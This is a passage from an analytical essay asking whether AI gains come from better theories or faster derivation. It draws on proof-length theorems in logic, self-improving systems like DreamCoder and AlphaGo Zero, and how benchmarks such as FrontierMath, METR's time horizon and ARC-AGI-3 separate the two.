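Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker touched on the question in a conversation, apparently from late 2023, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker brought up Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, in which people with big ideas did far worse than people who collected all the data they could and made their best guess. Deutsch replied that people who really have deep explanations don't write newspaper columns, and that extrapolating a trend is sometimes a kind of explanation. Tetlock's findings are good evidence that people can predict well without a deep theory in fields that have no reliable one, which may include politics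 but not physics.

Pinker and Deutsch agreed about children. Pinker said that a child needs about three years to learn to speak, while a system like GPT-4 needs the equivalent of 30,000 years. He thought children don't just look for patterns in sounds but try to work out what the speaker means. Deutsch said that they are forming explanations. The ten-thousandfold difference would be enormous in Chollet's formula, but not all of it is due to efficiency. As Pinker pointed out, children get extra information from the situations in which people speak, and they start with some idea of objects and of other people's intentions.

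### Pinker's argument about faster machines

Pinker argues against the idea of a runaway machine intelligence by pointing to the need for evidence. He thinks of intelligence as a set of mechanisms that solve certain problems in certain environments, not as a substance that a machine could keep accumulating. These mechanisms need knowledge to solve problems, and they can't deduce it from the position and speed of every particle in the universe. They have to explore the world, which they can do only as fast as events in it unfold, so Pinker concludes that knowledge will be the "rate limiting step". Deutsch agreed, adding that a machine would need experiments to improve its own hardware.

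Kelly made this argument about slow experiments against thinkism, and it doesn't depend on Popper. Someone who believed that scientists extract theories from data could also accept it, because the data would still take time to collect. Popper's view adds a different limit, because even with all the data, somebody has to think of the right theory, and running the old one faster won't produce it.

Deutsch's example is a machine built in 1900 to find a way of generating unlimited electricity. Nobody at the time would have guessed that the answer lay in the uranium atom. If its designers had restricted the machine to ideas that seemed relevant, it could have searched forever without inventing nuclear power. More speed would only have made it run out of ideas sooner. A universal list of programs has no such restriction, but it is so long that a machine would need a good idea of where to look.

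### Are all explainers equal except in speed and memory?

Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He is associated with the claim that two universal explainers can differ only in speed and memory. If this is true, the ability to make theories separates an intelligent system from a calculator, but once a system is a universal explainer, it can grow only in speed and memory, which hardware provides.

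In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch based the argument on the universal computer, which can carry out any computation that any physical object can, given enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program would let a computer do everything a person's mind can do. No mind, natural or artificial, could compute more than a universal computer can. If a person can also follow any program, given enough paper and patience, there seems to be no thought that a superior mind could have but a person could not.

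Deutsch's last step, from universal computation to universal explanation, is doubtful because carrying out the steps of a program is different from understanding them. A patient child could work through the code of a theorem prover by hand and arrive at a correct proof without understanding any of it. Deutsch needs the further premise that whoever can explain some things can come to understand all of them. This may be true of people, but it doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

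The list of differences also omits knowledge. Deutsch told Pinker that a universal computer comes with almost no knowledge, and that creating knowledge is the real problem. He can answer that two universal explainers could acquire the same knowledge, even if they don't have it now. But two explainers with the same memory, testing the same number of guesses per second, could still differ in how many guesses they need. One that tends to think of promising theories early might find the right one after a thousand guesses, while the other needs a trillion. Chollet's formula could rank them very differently if the better guesser also needed less evidence.

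A defender of the claim could say that good guessing is a kind of knowledge, which the second explainer could learn from the first. That saves the claim but makes it much weaker, because the second explainer might need longer than the age of the universe to find the better method alone. Pinker similarly argued that the chip in a washing machine may be universal, as Deutsch likes to say, but is impractical for running a modern video game.

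Deutsch's threshold would still explain why extra speed doesn't help Vinge's dog, which is not a universal explainer, whereas a person with a thousand years to think might understand almost anything. It would also mean that only Vinge's weak superhumanity is possible, since there would be no higher kind of mind. The 940 bits that a machine saves by finding a better theory would then measure growth in its knowledge, while its intelligence stayed the same.

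But nobody has a test for the threshold. One can prove that a computer is universal by showing that it can simulate another universal computer. There is no comparable proof for explaining, and no finite number of good explanations shows that a system could find all the others. Deutsch and Pinker disagreed even about a single poem ChatGPT had written. Pinker considered it "pretty creative", and Deutsch answered that a calculator can also produce a number nobody has seen before.

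## Do better theories amount to faster derivation, and does faster derivation produce better theories?

The measures described so far score theories in bits or ordinals and, separately, derivations in seconds or steps. But an improvement in one often leads to an improvement in the other. A new axiom can shorten the proof of something the old axioms already implied, and a machine that has worked through many derivations can learn to judge new cases without repeating the work.

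### Gödel's speed-up theorem

First-order arithmetic allows general claims only about whole numbers, second-order arithmetic also allows them about sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of such sets, and so on. Each version can prove statements that the previous one cannot. In 1936, Gödel announced that each also has far shorter proofs of some statements that the previous one can already prove.

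The theorem, as Ketland (2005) gives it in *Some more curious inferences*, is that for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof has some length l in the stronger system but more than g(l) in the weaker one. If g(l) is 2^l, such a statement whose shortest proof takes 100 steps in the stronger system needs more than 10^30 steps in the weaker one.

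Gödel never published a proof of his theorem on the lengths of proofs. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), he measured length in steps, but other logicians proved the theorem for length in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps in ordinary arithmetic, with addition and multiplication.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found in 1971 that almost any new axiom has this effect. Suppose that T is a theory containing basic arithmetic, that a program can list its axioms, and that T can't prove some statement A. Then adding A shortens some of T's old proofs by more than any computable function allows for. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives a short argument:

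1. Suppose that some computable function f does limit the saving. Whenever T + A proves one of T's theorems in n symbols, T proves it in at most f(n).
2. Take any statement B. Since A is an axiom of T + A, proving "A or B" there takes hardly more symbols than writing it down.
3. So if T proves "A or B" at all, it does so within a length that a program can calculate. The program could settle the matter by checking every proof up to that length.
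4. But T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with the denial of A. The program could therefore decide what follows from that theory, and no program can do this for a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic.

The theorems "A or B" are contrived, and the argument works even if A is false. So an axiom that shortens proofs isn't necessarily an improvement.

A better example is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If a shorter proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it exists, which would refute the statement and make the theory inconsistent. Anyone who assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can therefore prove the statement in a few lines. Peano arithmetic can also prove it without that assumption, by checking every shorter candidate, but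 the proof needs at least a googolplex symbols. Adding the assumption as an axiom leaves the theory's ordinal at ε₀, so an ordinal measure can miss an axiom that makes an enormous difference to what a machine can prove in practice.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos published a more concrete example in an article called "A Curious Inference". It starts from an object 1, an operation s that leads from each object to the next, a function f and a property D. Ketland lists the premises:

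f(n, 1) = s1

f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)

f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))

D(1)

If D(x), then D(sx)

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for ssss1. If the objects are the positive whole numbers, the first three premises define a function f whose values quickly become enormous.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
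| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of three twos is 2^(2^2), or 16, and a stack of four is 65,536. The value f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

The obvious proof goes from D(1) to D(2) to D(3) and so on up to D(f(5, 5)). Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. A faster computer would not help, because even the number of times its speed would have to double is an exponential stack of about 65,535 twos.

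In second-order logic, which allows statements about sets of objects, the proof takes less than a page. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that goes roughly as follows.

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, for every x it contains, also contains sx. Call an object a number if it belongs to every inductive set.
2. By the last two premises, the objects with property D form an inductive set. Every number therefore has D.
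3. The first row of the table, continued through all the numbers, contains only numbers. It starts with s1, and each entry is two applications of s after the one before.
4. If row n contains only numbers, so does the next row. That row also starts with s1, and each later entry is the value of row n at a position given by the entry just before it. That position is a number, so the value is too.
5. Four uses of step 4 lead from row 1 to row 5. So f(5, 5) is a number and has D.

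The proof never calculates how large f(5, 5) is. It depends on the definition in step 1, which refers to every inductive set. A first-order language can't express this definition because it can generalize only about objects. Allowing first-order lemmas would therefore not make the first-order proof feasible, as Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) point out in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*.

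Ketland also gives everyday examples. If there are 100 people in a room, and each lives in exactly one of the 99 houses on a street, then two of them share a house. Anyone who can count sees this at once. But a first-order derivation that avoids numbers and spells out "there are 100 people" with 100 variables would probably take more than 100 million symbols.

Boolos's example is hard to classify. The second-order proof assumes that a set exists for every condition one can write down, which seems to make the theory stronger. Yet this assumption yields no new first-order conclusions from first-order premises, so it is a conservative extension, like a definition. Ketland mentions a similar case, in which ACA₀ proves exactly the same statements of arithmetic as Peano arithmetic, but some of its proofs are vastly shorter. If a better theory must yield new conclusions, then these changes only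 make derivation faster, even though no physically possible processor could produce the same speed-up.

Automated theorem provers handled the derivation in Boolos's problem easily once a person had supplied the concepts. Benzmüller and colleagues gave several provers Boolos's premises and two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) is a number". The provers found the lemmas themselves, and one solved a variant of the problem in a few milliseconds. None could solve the problem without the definitions. In their 2026 paper, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto still describe inventing such definitions as something that provers generally don't do.

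### What lemmas can save

Ordinary lemmas can also shorten proofs enormously, without introducing any new kind of object. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that one can rewrite any first-order proof without lemmas. Logicians call this cut elimination, because "cut" is the rule that lets a proof use a lemma. Pudlak notes that this rewriting can greatly lengthen a proof, by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials would.

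Suppose a property holds for 0, and holds for x + 1 whenever it holds for x. A proof without lemmas that it holds for 65,536 has to apply the step from x to x + 1 65,536 times. This example simplifies Buss's construction in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*.

One can instead prove a lemma about jumps. Call a jump of size k safe if the property holds for y + k whenever it holds for y. A jump of size 1 is safe by assumption, and if a jump of size 2^x is safe, then so is one of size 2^(x+1), because it consists of two jumps of size 2^x. Using this lemma 16 times shows that a jump of size 65,536 is safe. A second lemma does the same for the exponent x and reduces the 16 uses to 4, and a third reduces those to 2. Each lemma reduces the number of steps to its logarithm, but also takes some work to state and prove.

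Adding lemmas to a theory does not change its deductive closure. *Explosion and Cut Required* quotes Boolos as writing that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in systems without lemmas. A mathematician with a good stock of lemmas and one with only the axioms accept the same theory, but only the first can use much of it.

### An exchange rate in bits

A machine has to find a proof as well as write it down. In 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how long a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, "except for the setting up of axioms". Nobody has shown that such slow growth is impossible, but Buss argues against it on the grounds that mathematics seems inherently difficult for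 people and machines alike.

A better theory can make universal search faster, because the search's time limit grows as 2^l with the length l of the program it has to find. Suppose a machine needs a 100-bit program to solve a problem, and a better theory lets it write the solution in 40 bits. The time limit then falls by a factor of 2^60, or about 10^18. Processor speed would have to double 60 times to match this, which would take 120 years at one doubling every two years.

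This calculation assumes that the machine searches this way. With a method whose running time grows only as 2^(l/2), the same theory would be worth 30 doublings. It also assumes that the shorter program runs as fast as the longer one. If the shorter program runs a thousand times slower, that cancels about ten of the sixty doublings. The number of bits also depends on the programming language, as it does with description length.

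The most important assumption is that the machine gets the theory without having to search for it. Suppose the 100-bit program consists of a 60-bit theory and 40 bits that apply it to the problem. If the machine can recognize a good theory before it has solved the problem, for example because the theory also explains other data, it can search in two stages. These take about 2^60 and 2^40 steps, so the total is close to 2^60 instead of 2^100. Later problems that need the same theory take only about 2^40 steps each. But if the machine can tell that the theory is good only by solving this one problem, it has to find all 100 bits together, which still takes about 2^100 steps. So the value of a theory to the machine depends partly on how many other problems it helps solve.

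When the old theory leaves a question open, no increase in derivation speed is equivalent to having the better theory. For example, a machine with only Kepler's laws couldn't derive the tides as one with Newton's theory can, however many times its derivation speed doubled.

### DreamCoder's library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that makes some of these savings for itself. Each task consists of a few examples, such as unsorted lists of numbers with the sorted versions, and DreamCoder has to find a program that fits them. It works in three phases:

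1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the most probable ones first.
2. It looks for pieces of code that the solutions share, and adds a piece to its library if this reduces the total description length of the library and the programs.
3. It trains a neural network to predict which library functions a task is likely to need. The training data include random programs that it makes up from the library.

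After six rounds on 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder had a function that finds the nth largest number in a list. It could then sort a list by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. That solution had five function calls, and the search for it took less than ten minutes. Written in the functions that DreamCoder started with, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. The speed of that search would have to double about 255 times to find the program in ten minutes.

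Only part of this gain comes from the library, because the network also guided the ten-minute search. Ellis and colleagues explain that the difficulty of the search is roughly b^d, where d is the number of calls and b is the number of plausible choices for each. With ten choices, a 32-call program takes up to 10^32 attempts. A library of twenty more functions raises the choices to thirty but might reduce the calls to five, which leaves about 24 million attempts. If the network then narrows each choice to four, the search takes at most about a thousand attempts. The estimate also covers only one particular long program, and a cleverer search in the original language might have found a different way to sort.

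The library contains only functions that DreamCoder can define from the original ones, so it plays the same role as a stock of lemmas. But DreamCoder assigns higher probability to shorter programs, so the library also changes which explanation the system selects when several fit the examples. The library therefore improves the theory from which the system generalizes, as well as speeding up the search.

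Later systems use language models for the search. In *LILO* (2023), Gabriel Grand and colleagues combined a language model that writes programs with a compression method that extracts shared code, and found that giving the extracted functions readable names and descriptions helped the model use them. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined two such systems for mathematics that had reported better scores, and found that the systems hardly ever reused what was in their libraries. The gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers. A growing library is therefore weak evidence of a better theory unless someone checks that the system uses it.

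### Training a network on its own search

DreamCoder uses the results of its searches to improve its later guesses. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, did this on a much larger scale. It started with the rules of Go and no human games. Given a position, its neural network output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win.

To choose a move, the program explored about 1,600 continuations, most of them following moves that the network rated highly. The search usually produced better move probabilities than the network's initial ones. The program then trained the network to reproduce these better probabilities and to predict the winner of the game. Better initial probabilities let the next search go further, and its results became the next training data. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes the same cycle in AlphaZero, the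 program's successor, as an amplification process that leads from random to superhuman play.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings for the finished program with and without search. The full program scored 5,185, and the network alone, which played its most probable move, scored 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet its rating was close to the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. The network could now judge many positions without the long calculation they would once have required.

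This looks like a theory that came from derivation. No new information about Go entered the system, since the rules already determine who wins from every position. But the network is a learned model, and its answers were much better after training.

A lesson that the network learns from search can be false, unlike a lemma. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training an opponent to exploit KataGo, a strong Go program of the same type. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played at a superhuman level. It played badly by ordinary standards, but it led KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged.

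### How much search does training replace?

Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how many positions each network examined before a move, from 1 to 512. On the largest board, a network with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This relationship held until the search was down to a single position.

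Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, because he had assumed that computation during play was much cheaper. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them. But a program pays for training once and for search at every move. If the original training costs C and all the searches the program will ever do cost S, then ten times the training pays off when

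10C + S/15 < C + S

This is true once S is more than about 9.6 times C. A program that plays only a few games should therefore search more, and one that plays millions should train more.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to search is the text a model writes while working on a problem, or the number of answers it produces before choosing one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues tested a Google model on mathematics problems. On easy and medium problems, extra computation on each answer could help it outperform a model 14 times as large. On the hardest problems, this helped very little, and more training was a more effective use of computation.

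Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates how a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), trades off against time to think. It uses charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, which show how the model's score on a mathematics competition rose with both. Ord reads them as showing that it would take 10,000 times as much of this training to match the effect of 100 times as much thinking. So ten times the training replaces only about three times the thinking, compared with fifteen times in Hex. This suggests that Jones's number is specific to Hex, but the estimate comes from one test and covers only one part of training, so the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

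### The knowledge production loop

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which depends on what a person has already learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to think through something new. One can define an AI system's crystallized intelligence as its performance with very little thinking, such as a single pass through a neural network, and its fluid intelligence as the improvement it gets from using all the thinking time available. By these definitions, AlphaGo Zero had a crystallized intelligence of 3,055 Elo points and a fluid intelligence of 2,130.

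By these definitions, fluid intelligence can fall even if the search stays the same. If a network learned to play perfectly, search could not improve its play, and the system's fluid intelligence in that game would be zero. The definition is useful for dividing a score, but it doesn't measure how good the search is.

AlphaGo Zero's training is an example of a knowledge production loop. Stored knowledge guides the system's thinking, the thinking produces new results, and the system adds those results to its store. The loop needs computation and a way to tell good results from bad ones. In Go, the rules determine who has won. A language model that writes a political forecast or a business plan gets no such feedback, or gets it only years later, and the range of things it might try is much larger.

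Where answers are easy to check, language models can complete the loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. The model also learned to write longer solutions, so part of this gain came from more thinking per problem. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 worked examples, produced mostly with the larger model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent when trained this way, but only 47.0 percent when trained by trial and error, so it learned more from the results of another system's long derivations than from its own attempts.

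A different loop would improve the method of thinking, such as the search algorithm, instead of the stock of knowledge. Discovering a better method might first require many rounds of ordinary knowledge production.

### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues give a mathematical account of how a reasoner can learn from its own derivations. They describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking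 only a limited amount.

Suppose a simple program prints one statement a day, and all its statements are theorems, but their proofs get longer so quickly that the prover falls further behind. If the market kept pricing new statements well below one dollar, a trader could buy them all and get rich as the proofs arrived. So the price of each statement on the day it is printed must approach one dollar as the days go on, even though its proof may be centuries away. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose claims came faster than Hardy could check them.

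Their result also applies to the kind of statement Pudlak uses to demonstrate speed-up. Let f be a very fast-growing computable function, and let the nth statement be that no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols. If the axioms are consistent, they imply each of these statements, but the proofs are enormously long. Adding the axioms' consistency as a new axiom makes the proofs very short. Without the new axiom, the market still comes to assign the statements high probability by learning from those already confirmed. Experience with derivation can therefore partly substitute for a stronger theory.

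If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, the market's price for it never settles at zero or at one dollar. The consistency of the axioms is one such statement, so the market's price for it always reflects some uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues did not design the algorithm for practical use. It has to process an ever-growing list of possible traders, and the guarantee doesn't limit how long the market may take to learn a pattern.

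### Where the distinction holds

Whether AlphaGo Zero got a better theory or faster derivation depends on what we count as its theory. If the theory is the rules of Go, the program only got better at deriving things from them, but if it is the network, the theory improved a great deal. The same choice arises for DreamCoder's library and the market's probabilities, and for these systems it is a matter of convention. Anyone who reports growth in "theory" or "speed" therefore needs to say which parts of the system they count as the theory.

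The choice matters in practice when the premises change. If the players agree on an unusual new rule, a program can apply it in its search right away, but some of the network's judgments will be wrong because they still reflect the old game. A tester can therefore change the rules and measure how far a system's performance drops to learn how much of its skill is stored and how much it can derive afresh.

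No amount of derivation can reach conclusions outside a theory's deductive closure, so for these the distinction between better theories and faster derivation doesn't depend on accounting. Derivation can still help improve a theory by revealing that it is wrong. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate how quickly the pull of the other planets should turn Mercury's orbit. The orbit was turning faster, by about 38 arcseconds per century (the modern figure is 43). Without that long calculation, nobody could have known that the observations disagreed with the theory.

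But the calculation didn't show what to change. Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet closer to the Sun, and astronomers searched for it for decades. In 1915, Einstein explained the difference with a new theory of gravity, which nobody could have derived from Newton's.

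## Which of the two do tests of current AI systems measure?

Most tests of current AI systems measure mainly derivation or mainly theory improvement, but few measure only one. A tester can measure derivation by giving a system all the premises it needs and seeing which of their consequences it reaches, or measure theory improvement by hiding the rules and seeing whether the system works them out.

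### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, is close to a pure test of derivation. Each problem has a definite answer that its author already knows and that follows from accepted mathematics.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers the hardest group of problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 that Epoch used for testing. In a second run it again solved six, including two new ones, for a total of eight. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of Tier 4. Epoch now considers the tier saturated, because scores near 100 percent leave little room for improvement.

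Epoch AI ran GPT-5, an older model, on FrontierMath 32 times, which in effect gave it more time. Epoch concluded that a hundred more attempts would not uncover a "gold mine" of further solutions. It also doubted that the many models it had run from that period would ever solve 70 percent of the problems, even with all their runs combined. So the later gain probably came from more than repeated attempts. Training may have taught newer models more lemmas, given them better judgment about what to try, or enabled them to follow one line of thought for longer, so the gain doesn't mean that they reason from stronger axioms.

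OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, so one could suspect that it trained its models with them in mind. Epoch keeps the other 20 private. The test has also contained many errors. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12. Comparing scores from before and after the corrections is therefore unreliable, because a right answer got no credit when the answer key was wrong.

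Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests how much a model can speed up code for training a small language model. Its May 2025 model made the code run about 3 times as fast, and its April 2026 model about 52 times as fast. The test measures the speed of the code that the model writes, not the speed of the model itself. The model may need a good idea to find a large speed-up.

The main objection to this test is that the result depends on the starting code. Wasteful code leaves much more room for improvement than code that experts have already optimized. The rise from 3 to 52 doesn't mean the newer model could speed up Anthropic's real training by anything like the same factor.

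### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later lowered its recent values by up to 20 percent. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

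The hours in this measure are how long a task takes humans, so they don't show how fast the machine works. A system that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs three days.

The horizon doesn't measure the quality of a theory either. A task may take a person eight hours because it requires a new hypothesis, has hundreds of routine steps, or involves first reading a manual that the machine has already learned. Suppose a system works in steps that would each take a person ten minutes, and has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task at each step. Its horizon is 69 steps, or eleven and a half hours. If its error rate falls to half a percent, its horizon doubles to 23 hours, even though it works no faster and produces no new ideas.

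### Open problems under a fixed budget

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao said that most evidence of AI systems solving research problems had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Developers announce their successes but not their failures. They often don't disclose how much computation they used or how much people helped, and it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that avoids most of these problems.

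The test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs such problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. The checker accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, so every success is a derivation from those axioms, and a model can't get credit for proposing a new one.

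GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 under these conditions. Two Claude models and two older OpenAI models solved none with the same budget, which suggests that Astra has an ability the others lack. (Adamczewski and Bloom's software initially charged Astra about half its real price, so its attempts ran past $300. They corrected for this by not counting a third solution, which had cost $405.)

They then spent far more. Over all attempts, including some with larger budgets, Astra solved five conjectures.

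| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, so eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time, but needed luck or more money to solve the last three. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Even an average success rate of 2 percent would have given those attempts a 97 percent chance of producing at least one solution, so most of the list was beyond Astra at these budgets.

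Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the results, counted 17 conjectures on the list as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. This looks like a large increase in ability within two months, but we can't compare the release with Epoch's runs without knowing OpenAI's costs and failures.

The score may also understate what the models can prove, because they have to formalize every proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in 18 pages of ordinary language. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. Memorization isn't a problem yet, because the models that Epoch had tested by late October finished training before anyone solved any of the problems.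 For later models, Epoch can leave out problems whose solutions they might have seen.

### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of theory improvement. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning before it can plan. It was made by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests Chollet started. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the score depends on whether an agent completes the levels and how many actions it takes. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that needs more actions than this gets less credit. The guide site Agentpedia calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency.

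The agent's thinking time doesn't count, so a faster processor doesn't raise the score. An agent that tries everything at random does badly even if it eventually wins. This is in the spirit of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because each action is a piece of experience the agent had to gather. Better derivation can still help, since an agent that works out more from each observation needs fewer observations.

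The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra had these scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
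|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. The games were equally hard to understand in both. Most likely, a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its theory of the game from its notes, and sometimes gets it wrong. If so, much of the difference in scores reflects memory rather than a better theory or faster derivation.

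Comparisons between models can also mislead when their harnesses differ. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how much Sol improved when its harness also kept its reasoning and compressed its history. Strands Agents, the maker of another harness, claims 99.95 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. This is the vendor's own figure, but it is consistent with the harness having a large effect on scores.

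Astra's play nevertheless looks like theory building. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in the second harness. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze with guards. It then added rules for combat, modeled the guards' patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened in the game. In the terms used for the planetary machine, it extended its theory and tested it for errors.

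ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and goals, and every action has a predictable effect, which is rarely true outside a game. Scores in one harness are also 97 to 100 percent, so the test can measure little further growth there.

### Laws of altered worlds

In law-discovery tests, the hidden rules are scientific laws. Language models' training data includes known laws such as Newton's, so a model could recall a law instead of discovering it. To prevent this, LLM-SRBench, from 2025, uses 111 known laws rewritten in unfamiliar forms and 128 made-up ones. For both kinds, the model receives a table of data and has to find the formula. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) object in *NewtonBench* that a model might still recognize a rewritten law and recall the original instead of working from the data. Made-up laws avoid this, but they may have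 little to do with real science.

NewtonBench instead changes the laws themselves, so that a force might, for example, fall with the cube of the distance rather than the square. Zheng and colleagues made 108 such laws from 12 real ones and placed each in three settings of increasing complexity, for 324 tasks. The model chooses its own experiments, such as setting two masses and the distance between them, then measuring the force. Its score is the share of tasks in which it finds a formula of the right form, even if the constants are wrong.

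OpenAI's GPT-5 found 75.9 percent of the laws overall, but only 40.3 percent when the hardest laws were part of the most complex systems. GPT-4.1, an earlier model that doesn't reason at length before answering, found 5.8 percent. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are more closely matched because they share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and scored 8.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1, which had extra training in reasoning, wrote about ten times as much and scored 43.4 percent. So a test of theory improvement can reward derivation, because a model that reasons for longer can work out what more hypotheses predict and reject those that don't fit.

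Faster calculation did not always help, though. When Zheng and colleagues gave the models a tool for running code, the weaker ones improved, but some of the stronger ones did worse. Those stronger models used the tool to fit constants to a formula they already had and stopped looking for a better one. This is limited but direct evidence that faster derivation can lead to worse theories.

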